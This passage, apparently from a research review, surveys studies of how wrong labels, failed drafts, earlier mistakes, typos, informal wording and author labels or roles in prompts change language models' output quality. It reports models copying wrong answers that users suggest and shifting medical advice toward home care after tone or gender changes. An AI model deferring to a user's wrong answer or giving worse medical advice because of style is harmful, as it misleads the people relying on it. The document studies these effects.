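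*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) argues that the averages hid much larger losses. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, which would be roughly 30 points if every label were wrong. The loss varied greatly between datasets and was smallest on tasks where the models barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so including these tasks lowers the average loss. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones.

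Part of that 80-point loss may come from the choice of measure. If most posts in a dataset are harmless, swapping the labels also makes "hateful" the most common label in the prompt. A model that merely favored the most common label would then lose most of its accuracy. For classification, Min and colleagues used a score that weights each label equally, which reduces this problem. In both papers, consistently wrong labels do more harm than random ones, and a model can copy a consistent error more easily.

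### Swapped labels and the heads that copy them

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside models to see how wrong labels take effect. In their main experiment, they swapped the labels consistently. With news articles, for example, every world story might be labeled "sports", every sports story "business", and so on in a cycle. They gave the models up to 40 demonstrations for each of 14 datasets, with either correct or swapped labels. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 points less accurate after swapped labels than after correct ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, and an even mix of correct and swapped labels lowered it by 12.

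To test whether GPT-J was copying errors or was confused, Halawi and colleagues examined its wrong answers on the nine datasets with more than two labels. GPT-J chose the swapped label more often as the number of demonstrations grew. After 40 demonstrations, it did so about twice as often as at the start. This indicates copying, because a confused model would spread its errors over all the labels.

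Halawi and colleagues then looked for where in the computation the copying begins. A transformer processes text in a series of layers that each update its activations, then converts the final activations into probabilities for the next token. They applied this conversion to the activations after each earlier layer, a technique known as the logit lens, to see what answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

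In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and swapped labels. In GPT-J, the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with swapped ones. Halawi and colleagues call this fall "overthinking", because the model would have done better if it had stopped at an earlier layer. They found it in all 11 models they tested, including three instruction-tuned ones.

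They next switched off parts of GPT-J in the layers after layer 16. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's activations separately.

| Parts of GPT-J switched off after layer 16 | Accuracy, swapped labels | Accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Everything | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
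| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Switching off only the attention heads in the late layers helped as much as switching off those layers entirely, so most of the damage there comes from information the heads bring in from the demonstrations. The benefit was much smaller in two other models. Switching off all the late layers raised accuracy with swapped labels from 42.0 to 44.6 percent in GPT2-XL and from 45.2 to 46.1 percent in GPT-NeoX.

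Researchers already knew of induction heads, which find an earlier passage similar to the current one and copy what followed it. Halawi and colleagues looked for "false induction heads", which find earlier examples of the same class as the new one and copy their wrong label. In a toy task where the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head responds to "beet" by attending to those three "sport" labels and making "sport" more probable. They scored each head $h$ by

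$$\mathrm{PM}^h=\sum_{\text{same class}}\mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}}\mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i)$ is the attention that the head pays to the label $y_i$ of an earlier example while processing the new input $x$, and $L$ is the number of labels. The score is high for a head that concentrates on the labels of examples from the new input's own class. With classes of equal size, it is zero for a head that attends to all labels equally.

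Removing the five highest-scoring heads, about 1 percent of the heads in GPT-J, reduced the performance gap between correct and swapped labels by 38.9 percent on average. Performance with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points, and removing five random heads barely helped. The five heads were chosen using only the toy task, so the same heads evidently copy labels in many kinds of text.

This is direct evidence of surface continuation. The heads find a similar example and repeat its label, which requires recognizing that a beet is like a tomato but doesn't require estimating who wrote the list. But the heads explain less than half of the gap, and Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed other components.

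Swapped labels are also an odd way to portray incompetence, because someone who labels every vegetable "sport" can tell vegetables from other things and may be using the words in a private code. A model that adopted the code would be following a competent author. To test whether the models were only learning new names for the classes, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in a film-review task. When the demonstrations were wrong, the early layers did better than chance with the real words but not with the letters. The early layers therefore rely on what the labels ordinarily mean, but the later ones could still be learning the code.

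Even so, the logit lens shows that GPT-J was closer to the right answer partway through its computation than at the end, which accuracy alone could not reveal. The wrong labels had not removed its ability to do the task, much as a low rating did not remove Maia-2's knowledge of the board.

### A failed attempt at the same problem

Besides demonstrations, which answer other questions, a prompt can contain a failed attempt at the question the model has to answer. This is common when people use one model to revise the work of another. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 chat-trained models that reason at length before answering. The eight tasks covered contest mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles.

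The researchers first had the open-weight models solve every problem unaided and collected wrong solutions from the three best on each task. They kept only problems on which these three had produced at least two right and two wrong solutions. Each model then solved the problems either unaided or after seeing one or two of the wrong solutions as drafts. When the researchers included a draft, they instructed the model to check it step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution. The table shows accuracy on ten problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, with 16 attempts at each.

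| Model | No draft | One draft | Two drafts | One draft, marked as wrong | One draft, no instruction to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% | 76.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 48.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% | 17.5% | 41.3% |

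Ten problems is a small sample, but larger sets gave similar results. On 653 number puzzles, one failed draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 78.3 to 41.6 percent. GPT-5 lost about 6 points on each of two other sets of contest problems, more than it lost on this one. Good models solve each of these problems only some of the time, so a draft would probably make less difference on easier ones.

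GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell by 34 points when the prompt contained a draft and an instruction to check it, but by only 11 without the instruction (last column). Most of its loss on these problems therefore depended on the instruction, which made little difference for Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B. Cheng and colleagues point out that checking can make a model aware of mistakes but also makes its response longer, which can hurt accuracy.

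To test whether the models were following the drafts, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 6, one solution is 4 × 6 × (3 − 2). A failed draft might be (6 + 2) × 3 − 4, which makes 20. Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations where branches meet. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of nodes that must be added, removed or relabeled to turn one into the other. For example, replacing the minus in the failed draft with a plus produces a tree at a distance of one from the draft's.

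Solutions that the models wrote after seeing a failed draft were closer to it than solutions they wrote unaided, even when the researchers deleted a line allowing the models to reuse sound ideas from the draft. The models were thus picking up the structure of that particular draft, not only its final answer.

Telling the model several times that the draft was wrong, and warning it not to copy the answer, did not reliably help. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse than with an unmarked draft. Nemotron-32B recovered more than half of the accuracy it had lost. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, several models did better than they had without a draft, probably because knowing that one option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from. Nemotron-32B rose from 67.2 to 80.3 percent.

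In the Game of 24, the warning brought GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy back to 74.4 percent, close to the 78.3 percent it reached without a draft. But the models' solutions still resembled the draft more than the solutions they wrote without it. A model can therefore regain most of its accuracy while still following the structure of a bad attempt, so similarity to the draft and loss of quality should be measured separately.

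The idea that the model infers an incompetent author poorly explains these results. The drafts came from some of the best models in the study, so apart from the error they should read like competent work. The prompt also gives the model the role of a reviewer, not the draft's author, and a model that distinguished the two would have no reason to write like a weak mathematician. The solutions stayed close to the drafts, which fits the simpler explanation that a model reuses text from its prompt. But the tree analysis covers only one puzzle, and in the other tasks Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether an error was repeated from the draft or new.

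### Repeating the same wrong answer

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) did separate them in *Pigeonholing*, which tested ten chat-trained models in two situations. In one, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the user has already asked the same question several times, and the assistant has given the same wrong answer each time without the user objecting. The researchers wrote these earlier turns themselves.

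For three small open-weight models, accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell by 10 to 42 percent after one earlier mistake and by 24 to 62 percent after five. For the larger models GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on problems about geometric shapes fell by an average of 37 percent when the conversation contained earlier wrong answers, and by 39 percent when the user suggested a wrong answer. In programming, the drops were 36 and 45 percent, though the researchers used only problems that each model had failed on its first try. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that success on long tasks also falls once a model's own mistakes are in the prompt.

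Nam and colleagues gave seven small models difficult four-option science questions to find out what kind of mistakes the models made. The researchers picked the wrong answer in the prompt at random from the three wrong options, so a model that ignored it would match it in about a third of its errors. After two earlier mistakes, 45 to 87 percent of the models' wrong answers repeated the one shown, and after ten, 75 to 99 percent did. Most of the drop in accuracy after many turns therefore came from copying the error shown.

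The exception was Gemma-2-2B when the user suggested the wrong answer. Only 35 percent of its errors matched the suggestion, about what chance would give. If its accuracy on these questions also fell, that would suggest a general decline, but one small model in one condition is very weak evidence.

The models also became more confident, in the sense that they gave the same answer more consistently, whether or not they would have described themselves as sure. Nam and colleagues asked each question 50 times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 2 bits if it spreads its answers evenly over four options. Qwen3-4B's entropy fell from 0.78 bits with no earlier answers in the prompt to 0.15 after two wrong ones and 0.02 after ten.

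A model that infers an incompetent author should usually spread its answers more widely, as in the example with random labels, because someone who doesn't know the answer might choose any of the options. Falling entropy suggests instead that the model is predicting one specific answer. That is a sensible prediction even for a competent author, since a person who has answered a question the same way ten times without hearing any objection will probably do so again.

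The models also followed correct examples, and their solutions became less varied regardless of the example's quality. In one programming task, the program must decide whether swapping at most two of three cards puts them in the order "abc". Claude Sonnet 4.6 would normally write a short program that counts the letters out of place. The researchers inserted a clumsy but correct solution that listed the answer for every possible order. They presented it five times as the assistant's previous answer, and did the same with such solutions for four similar tasks. On three of the five tasks, Sonnet then wrote the same solution in all 50 attempts, where it had previously written 13, 3 and 27 different ones.

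Comparing users' wrong suggestions with the assistant's own earlier mistakes also gives evidence against author inference. A wrong suggestion is evidence about the user's competence, but the assistant writes the answer. If the model did worse because it inferred a less competent writer, the assistant's own mistakes should do more harm. In programming, however, one wrong suggestion from the user did more harm than five earlier mistakes by the assistant. The model could have been deferring to the user or copying whatever answer the prompt contained.

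### Errors on other questions

When a prompt contains a wrong answer to the question being asked, a model that repeats it could always have copied it. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test that can distinguish copying from a general decline in accuracy. The researchers gave two speech models, which answer questions about recordings, a conversation with a fixed number of earlier turns. They replaced neutral turns with speech that supported one wrong answer. Each replacement raised that answer's score relative to the correct one by 0.260 in one model and 0.089 in the other. Speech supporting a different wrong answer changed the score by only 0.008 and −0.001. The models shifted towards the specific answer that the speech supported, with almost no shift towards wrong answers in general.

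Mistakes on earlier, different problems give a model less to copy. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) reports results for three Qwen models on several mathematical problems in one session. A model's accuracy on the later problems was within about half a point of a baseline condition when it had solved the first problem, but 19.7 points below that baseline when it had got the first problem wrong. This looks more like the general decline that author inference predicts. But a model may also have carried a faulty method from one problem to the next, and accuracy alone does not show whether the later errors were new.

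## Typos, informal language and weak writing in the prompt

Many prompts contain typos, slang or awkward English but no bugs or wrong answers. If a model matches its output to the writer's apparent ability, these should also lower the quality of its output, at least slightly, because they are weak evidence that the writer is careless or less knowledgeable. But bad writing can also lead to a bad answer without the model inferring anything about the writer.

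### How bad writing could lower quality

Suppose someone asks, "A shop sells 12 pens for 18 dollars. How much do 30 pens cost?" The table shows three worse versions of the question.

| What goes wrong | Question |
|---|---|
| Information is missing | A shop sells pens for 18 dollars. How much do 30 pens cost? |
| Words break into unfamiliar tokens | A shpo slels 12 pnes for 18 dollars. How mcuh do 30 pnes cost? |
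| The writer seems less able | so this shop they got 12 pens for 18 dollars, how much is it gonna be if i want 30 |

Nobody can answer the version of the prompt that leaves out the number 12. If output gets worse because information is missing, its quality should depend on which details are missing, not on how well the rest of the prompt is written.

A person can easily read the misspelled version, but it may be harder for a model to process. A common word like "sells" is usually a single token, but the tokenizer splits "slels" into several tokens that rarely occur together. If this splitting causes the loss, misspellings should do harm but slang made of familiar words should not.

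The informal version keeps every detail and uses familiar words. If it still gets a worse answer, the model may be matching the quality of its answer to the kind of writer it infers. If so, signs of a weak writer should make the answer worse even when they appear in a sentence that doesn't matter to the task.

A typo can affect a model's output in several ways. Turning 18 into 81 changes the question, while misspelling "dollars" splits the word into smaller tokens and makes the writer look careless.

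### Writing requests in weak English

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied how a user's command of English affects the responses they get. They collected about 174,000 real chatbot prompts in English and Chinese, all for writing tasks such as drafting emails, editing and writing fiction. A language model then translated the Chinese prompts into English at set skill levels, from 1 to 4, on five dimensions of a standard scale for grading learners' essays: content, organization, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation).

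This produced 190,911 English variants. One prompt begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" at the lowest level, while at the highest level the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

The researchers gave 5,000 of the variants to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the responses from 1 to 5. Prompts with worse spelling or grammar did not lead to systematically more mistakes in the responses. But in a separate analysis of three models, weaker content, organization and vocabulary in the prompt were associated with weaker responses on the same essay scale.

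Weaker prompts also got less useful responses. Each additional point on a prompt dimension was associated with a response quality score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, after adjusting for model size, prompt length and response length. The estimate leaves out organization, which overlapped too much with the other four dimensions. If the effects add up, raising those four from 1 to 4 would add roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.21 points higher.

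Content and mechanics had the largest effects on quality. Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities, but the large effect of mechanics doesn't fit that conclusion well. A model can avoid copying a user's spelling errors and still give a worse answer because of them.

The automatic judge's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with the average scores of two human raters on 100 responses. Random errors by the judge would only make the estimates less precise, but a consistent bias could make badly written prompts look worse than well-written ones. For example, if the judge gave higher scores for rich vocabulary, and models used richer words in reply to richer prompts, those replies would score higher even if they were no more useful.

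A more serious problem is that the judge saw a good reference translation instead of the prompt the model had received, so that it would compare every response with the same request. If a weak translation left out a detail, the response lost marks for ignoring something that wasn't in the model's prompt. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some meaning was lost.

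The content dimension is especially hard to interpret. The translating model was instructed to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate" at the lowest level and to include specific details at the highest. A prompt with weak content may therefore ask for less, in which case a plain answer may be the right one. However, the content level had almost no correlation with how well the 100 translations preserved the meaning.

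Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, using the same three models. Prompts with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still got better responses, but organization made almost no difference, and prompts with better grammar got slightly worse responses. Because the paired prompts had similar meanings, lost content is less likely to explain the effects of vocabulary and mechanics. But a model that answers simple words with simple words may be adapting to its reader rather than writing as a less able person would.

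### Missing details in beginners' prompts

Programming tasks allow a cleaner test because a program can check the answer. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu et al., 2024) analyzed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a few examples of what a function should do and described the function in words. An OpenAI code model then wrote the function, and the student could revise the description if the code failed its tests.

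For each task, experts listed the details that a good description needs. One student explained how to add up a grocery bill with tax but forgot to mention rounding to two decimal places, and the code failed until the student added it. When a student's final description contained every detail, the code passed 86 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when at least one was missing.

Students who include every detail may also write better in other ways, so the researchers tested wording separately. They swapped technical terms in the prompts for other terms that students use, one concept at a time, and had two Llama 3.1 models write the code. Correcting nonstandard terms did not reliably improve the results. Some nonstandard terms made the results worse, but often because they meant something else. In Python, for example, a "set" is different from a list, and printing a value is different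 from returning it.

These results make it unlikely that models write worse code because a description sounds like a beginner's. However, the tasks were easy, and a description of a function gives less evidence of programming skill than a buggy function does.

### Typos in reasoning problems

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested typos on four kinds of questions. They changed one character in 10 percent of the words, either replacing it with one from a neighboring key or swapping it with the next letter. For comparison, they added filler words such as "um". The table shows accuracy on school math problems.

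| Model | Original | Neighboring key | Swapped characters | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 97% | 93% | 82% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 96% | 87% | 73% | not tested |

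The GPT-5.4 figures come from only 100 problems, but extended reasoning clearly did not remove the effect of typos.

Part of the loss comes from typos that change numbers. If a typo turns 18 into 81, a model can solve the new problem correctly and still get no credit. Of the problems they had solved without typos, the four smaller models failed 77 percent when swapped characters affected a number and 33 percent when the swaps left the numbers intact, so typos in words can also do harm.

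The most useful test for author inference used math problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Typos in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 percentage points, but typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by only 2.5, with a margin of error that included zero. A model that lowered its quality to match a careless writer should have done worse in both cases, because typos in either place make the writer look equally careless.

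Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to broken tokens, which change what the model reads and draw its attention away from other words. Llama-3.3-70B's scores on the math problems support this explanation. It scored 95 percent without errors and 79 percent with swapped characters, but 93 percent when words were replaced with others that sound the same, which leaves whole words intact. Confusing similar-sounding words also makes a writer look careless, so the small drop is further evidence against author inference.

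Another of their controls, which compared typos with harmless extra words that made the prompt equally long, is less convincing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2 percent with the extra words and 64.2 percent with neighboring-key typos, a difference that could easily be noise on 500 problems. With swapped characters it scored higher, at 68.2 percent.

Other typo tests give mixed results. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), the accuracy of three Qwen3 models on contest mathematics generally fell as the share of typos rose to 70 percent, though the largest model was affected least. *LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear trend on difficult science questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) found in a small test of legal questions that models did worse with typos, even though they explicitly noted them.

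### Informal questions and search

Some systems search a collection of documents before they answer, so bad writing can also do harm through the search. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested such systems in *Out of Style*, using nine chat-trained models and rewritten versions of 5,000 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows the relative drop in correct answers on two of the datasets, averaged over the models.

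| Change to the question | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| More polite | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Less formal | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Harder to read | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| Typos | 20.6% | 10.1% |
| Translated into Afrikaans and back | 33.9% | 26.6% |

The order does not follow the writer's apparent ability. The harder-to-read versions use elaborate language, such as "upcoming cinematic production" for "new movie", yet they did more harm than the informal ones. Translation into Afrikaans and back could also damage names, turning "HMS Blankney" into "HMS Blankey", for example.

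Much of the loss came from search. On PopQA, rewriting the questions lowered performance by an average of 22.53 percent with search and 10.78 percent without it. Without search, informal wording made almost no difference.

The scoring also exaggerated some losses, because it checked whether the model's text contained the exact reference answer. On MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, informal wording lowered Qwen2.5-72B's score by 20.7 percent under this method, but by only 4.1 percent when another model judged the answers.

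### Errors in a translation request

The most direct way to add errors to a prompt without losing information is to put them in the instruction and leave the material the model has to work on unchanged. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, using six models and three language pairs. They introduced seven kinds of errors into four translation requests, but never altered the names of the languages or the text to translate.

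The drop in translation scores correlated with the amount of change to the instruction at 0.77 for random character errors, 0.49 for realistic spelling errors, 0.44 for informal wording and 0.18 for the simple phrasing of a language learner. These correlations measure how consistent each effect was, not how large it was. Switching to a different error-free request usually made more difference than adding realistic errors.

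The translations themselves mostly stayed the same. Scores fell because the models added comments, repeated the instruction or answered in the wrong language, though GPT-4o-mini's lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Most of this is hard to explain as quality matching, since a model that inferred a less able writer should have translated less well. Some models even translated correctly when a person could no longer read the instruction, presumably because they could work out the task from the language names and the text.

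### Typos and tone in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT (2025) studied medical advice, where a change of tone could affect someone's care. They rewrote patients' messages in nine ways, gave them to four models, and recorded whether the models recommended managing the problem at home. The table shows how much some of the rewrites increased that recommendation, in percentage points, beyond the variation the researchers found when they asked about the original message again.

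| Change to the message | Advice on home care changed | Wrongly advised home care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, colorful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Swapping the patient's gender, which gives no evidence of ability, led the models to wrongly advise staying at home more often than typos did. The models shifted towards recommending less care rather than giving worse advice in general, since their overall accuracy did not change.

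Gourabathina and colleagues also tested how well models diagnosed 1,333 cases written by clinicians, some presented as conversations with a simulated patient. Accuracy fell by about 7 percent on average whether they added typos, inserted spaces, changed everything to capitals or swapped the patient's gender. They interpret this as general brittleness, which fits the similar losses better than the idea that the models were inferring who wrote the prompt.

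Tone may also carry medical information. A hesitant or dramatic description can change how serious a symptom sounds, and *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) warns that altered versions of a patient's case may hide or play down clinical details.

Dialect would be a better test because a fluent speaker can give every detail in familiar words. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models associate African American English with stereotypes. That evidence suggests models draw conclusions about the speaker, but not that they answer less accurately. Cao and colleagues leave dialect to future work.

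### The same text in different tokens

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split the words of the prompt into smaller tokens than usual, for example "cat" into "c" and "at", but kept every character, so no information was lost. Across 20 tests, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 percent of its usual performance with randomly split words, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7 percent, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1 percent. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the effect varies considerably between languages.

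Unfamiliar tokens can therefore lower the quality of a model's output even when the text is intact, so they are a plausible reason that typos do harm even when they leave the numbers unchanged. Informal wording and beginners' terms seem to matter little to chat-trained models once a prompt contains all the necessary information. Zhou and colleagues did find an effect of vocabulary in matched prompts, and it may be real, but the evidence comes from three models and an imperfect judge.

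Unlike instruction-tuned models, base models responded to the split words with misspellings of their own. When Zheng and colleagues gave them requests divided into single characters, at most 32 percent of the words they wrote were common English words. Asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear", although the request contained no such misspellings. The researchers propose that both kinds of model process the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes, but only base models imitate them. They traced the difference to instruction tuning, particularly its separation of the user's request from the assistant's response.

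This is the clearest case here of a model writing badly because its prompt seemed badly written. The model may have inferred what kind of author wrote the prompt, but it may also have just continued the pattern of apparent misspellings.

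## Labels that tell the model how skilled the writer is

Bugs, wrong answers and misspellings give a model something to copy, so it is hard to tell whether the model has inferred anything about the writer. A label gives it much less to copy. If someone adds the line "Written by a senior engineer" to the top of the programmer's file and the next function improves, the model can't have copied the improvement from the label, because the label contains no code.

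In the mixture formula, a label is further evidence about the type of author. Suppose that the chance of finding a label $\ell$ on a file depends only on whether the programmer is careful or careless. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{p(\text{careless}\mid\ell,\text{prompt})}{p(\text{careful}\mid\ell,\text{prompt})}=\frac{p(\text{careless}\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\text{careful}\mid\text{prompt})}\times\frac{p(\ell\mid\text{careless})}{p(\ell\mid\text{careful})}.$$

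In the earlier worked example, the odds that the programmer was careless were 0.090 to 0.035, or about 2.6 to 1, after one buggy function. If careful programmers call themselves senior engineers ten times as often as careless ones do, adding that label lowers the odds to about 0.26 to 1 and the predicted bug rate from 23 to 10 percent. If both groups use the label equally often, it changes nothing. No label can bring the predicted rate below 5 percent, the rate for careful programmers.

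A label can therefore raise quality only if the model has learned to associate it with better text, and only as far as the model can write such text. Developers can teach the association by adding labels to the training text. A user who types "You are an expert programmer" depends on what the model has already learned about such sentences. The comment naming Andrey Petrov as author in the Copilot experiment also depended on this, and its effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

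### Labels added during training

CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues published in 2019, is an early example of training with labels. They started each training document with a control code for its kind of text, so that a user could later ask for that kind by starting with the same code. DeepMind applied the idea more directly to skill in AlphaCode, a 2022 system that writes programs for coding contests. DeepMind trained it on correct and incorrect contest submissions, labeled as such, and always asked for a correct one when using it.

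In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues labeled much smaller pieces of text. One of their reasons for using labels was Chen and colleagues' finding that Codex matches the quality of its code to the prompt. They trained separate models to avoid offensive language, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to follow PEP 8, the standard style guide for Python.

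They first divided the training documents into segments, which were sentences in prose and lines in code. A program gave each segment $x^i$ a score $R(x^i)$. For offensive language, for example, the score came from a classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. Each segment then received a marker

$$c^i=\begin{cases}\text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i)\ge t,\\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

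where $t$ is a threshold that the researchers chose. The model trained on the marked text by ordinary next-token prediction, so it learned what usually follows each marker. To get good text, the researchers started the model's output with the good marker. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that they also set the probability of the bad marker to zero during writing, since the model could otherwise have produced that marker itself and continued with bad text.

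The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. A model trained in the usual way wrote text with an average toxicity score of 0.0141, on a scale from 0 to 1. Text from the model trained with markers scored 0.0011, about a thirteenth of that. Adding markers only in a short final phase of training reduced offensive text much less.

The researchers also tried removing the low-scoring documents from the training text. This gave better results on Python style, but across the three tasks the markers offered the best balance between avoiding unwanted text and predicting text well. A model trained with markers can still learn facts and language from those documents. However, its predictions matched GPT-3's less closely than an ordinary model's did. *Aligning language models with human preferences* suggests that this happened because text from GPT-3 contains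 no markers and was therefore unlike the model's training text.

Korbak and colleagues scored the finished models with the same programs that had labeled the training text, so the models may partly have learned what those programs detect. Politeness and tidy layout are also different from skill, since the careless planet function could follow PEP 8 and still return nothing for Earth and Mercury. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn two standards of writing from the same collection and produce one of them on request. The model can do this without representing an author, because the markers describe single sentences and lines.

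### Web addresses as labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used a label that most web text already has, the address of the site it came from. For the first 90 percent of training, they put this address above each document and computed the loss only on the document's tokens, so the model learned to use the address but not to predict it. For the last 10 percent, they left the addresses out. Without this final phase, the model did much worse than a standard model when a prompt had no address. On a set of hard science questions, for example, it scored 28.8 percent, compared with 42.7 percent for the standard model.

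The main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7 percent on ten sets of questions, with five worked examples and no address before each question. A standard model trained on the same text averaged 55.7 percent. Reaching 56.7 percent took a standard model 240 billion tokens. The gains were uneven, and each figure comes from a single training run, but the method also helped models of other sizes and models trained on two other text collections.

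Gao and colleagues conclude from tests with scrambled addresses that addresses help in training mainly by showing the model which documents share a source. In terms of the mixture formula, the address gives the model part of what a standard model has to infer from the text.

The researchers then put a made-up web address in the prompt to suit each set of questions, such as the address of a fact quiz site. This raised the average score of the model trained with addresses by 0.5 points and that of the standard model by 0.1. The model trained with addresses should gain more if models must learn a label in training, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

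Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no worked examples. The table shows the accuracy of the model trained with addresses.

| Address in the prompt | Easy science | Hard science | Common sense | Open-book science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

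On hard science and open-book science, the trivia address helped about as much as five worked examples. With those examples, the model had scored 44.1 and 51.2 percent. This suggests that the address brought out an ability the model already had. But a trivia address also indicates that a factual question and a correct answer will follow, so the model may have recognized the task rather than inferred that the writer was knowledgeable. The losses caused by the 4chan address are harder to explain this way, but most of them are small.

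A model can also learn what a web address means without special training, since ordinary web text often mentions addresses. When Gao and colleagues started the output with Wikipedia's address, even the standard model wrote less toxic text, though the effect was larger in the model trained with addresses.

### Telling a chat model that it is an expert

Most people who use labels write them as roles, such as "You are an expert in physics". In a 2023 experiment, Salewski and colleagues asked Vicuna-13B, an open chat-trained model, to answer exam questions in different roles. The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of four-option questions on many subjects. For a question on computer security, the role could be an expert in that subject, in another technical subject, or in an unrelated field such as world religions. Other roles were neutral, such as "student" and "average person".

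The researchers averaged the results over six wordings of the request and plotted them without giving exact figures. In all four broad fields of MMLU, Vicuna was most accurate in the role of an expert in the question's subject, less accurate as an expert in a related subject, and less accurate still as an expert in an unrelated one. In the role of the matching expert, it got more than 60 percent of the world religions questions right, but on high school macroeconomics it did little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that a role makes little difference when the model can't do the task well in any role.

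These results fit author inference, since an expert in religion should know more about religion than an engineer does. However, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment had no condition without a role. The unsuitable roles may have lowered Vicuna's accuracy while the suitable ones left it unchanged.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) compared 162 roles with no role on 2,410 MMLU questions covering 26 subjects. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". Across nine chat-trained models from four families, no role significantly improved accuracy, and some reduced it. For two of the Qwen2.5 models, no role had a measurable effect. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than other roles, the same order that Salewski and colleagues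 found.

Zheng and colleagues also report that picking the best role for each question would raise accuracy considerably, but that none of their methods for picking it worked reliably. The potential gain is unsurprising because, if a model's answers vary at all, at least one of 162 attempts at a four-option question will often be right by luck, even if the roles have no effect.

### Tailored experts and irrelevant details

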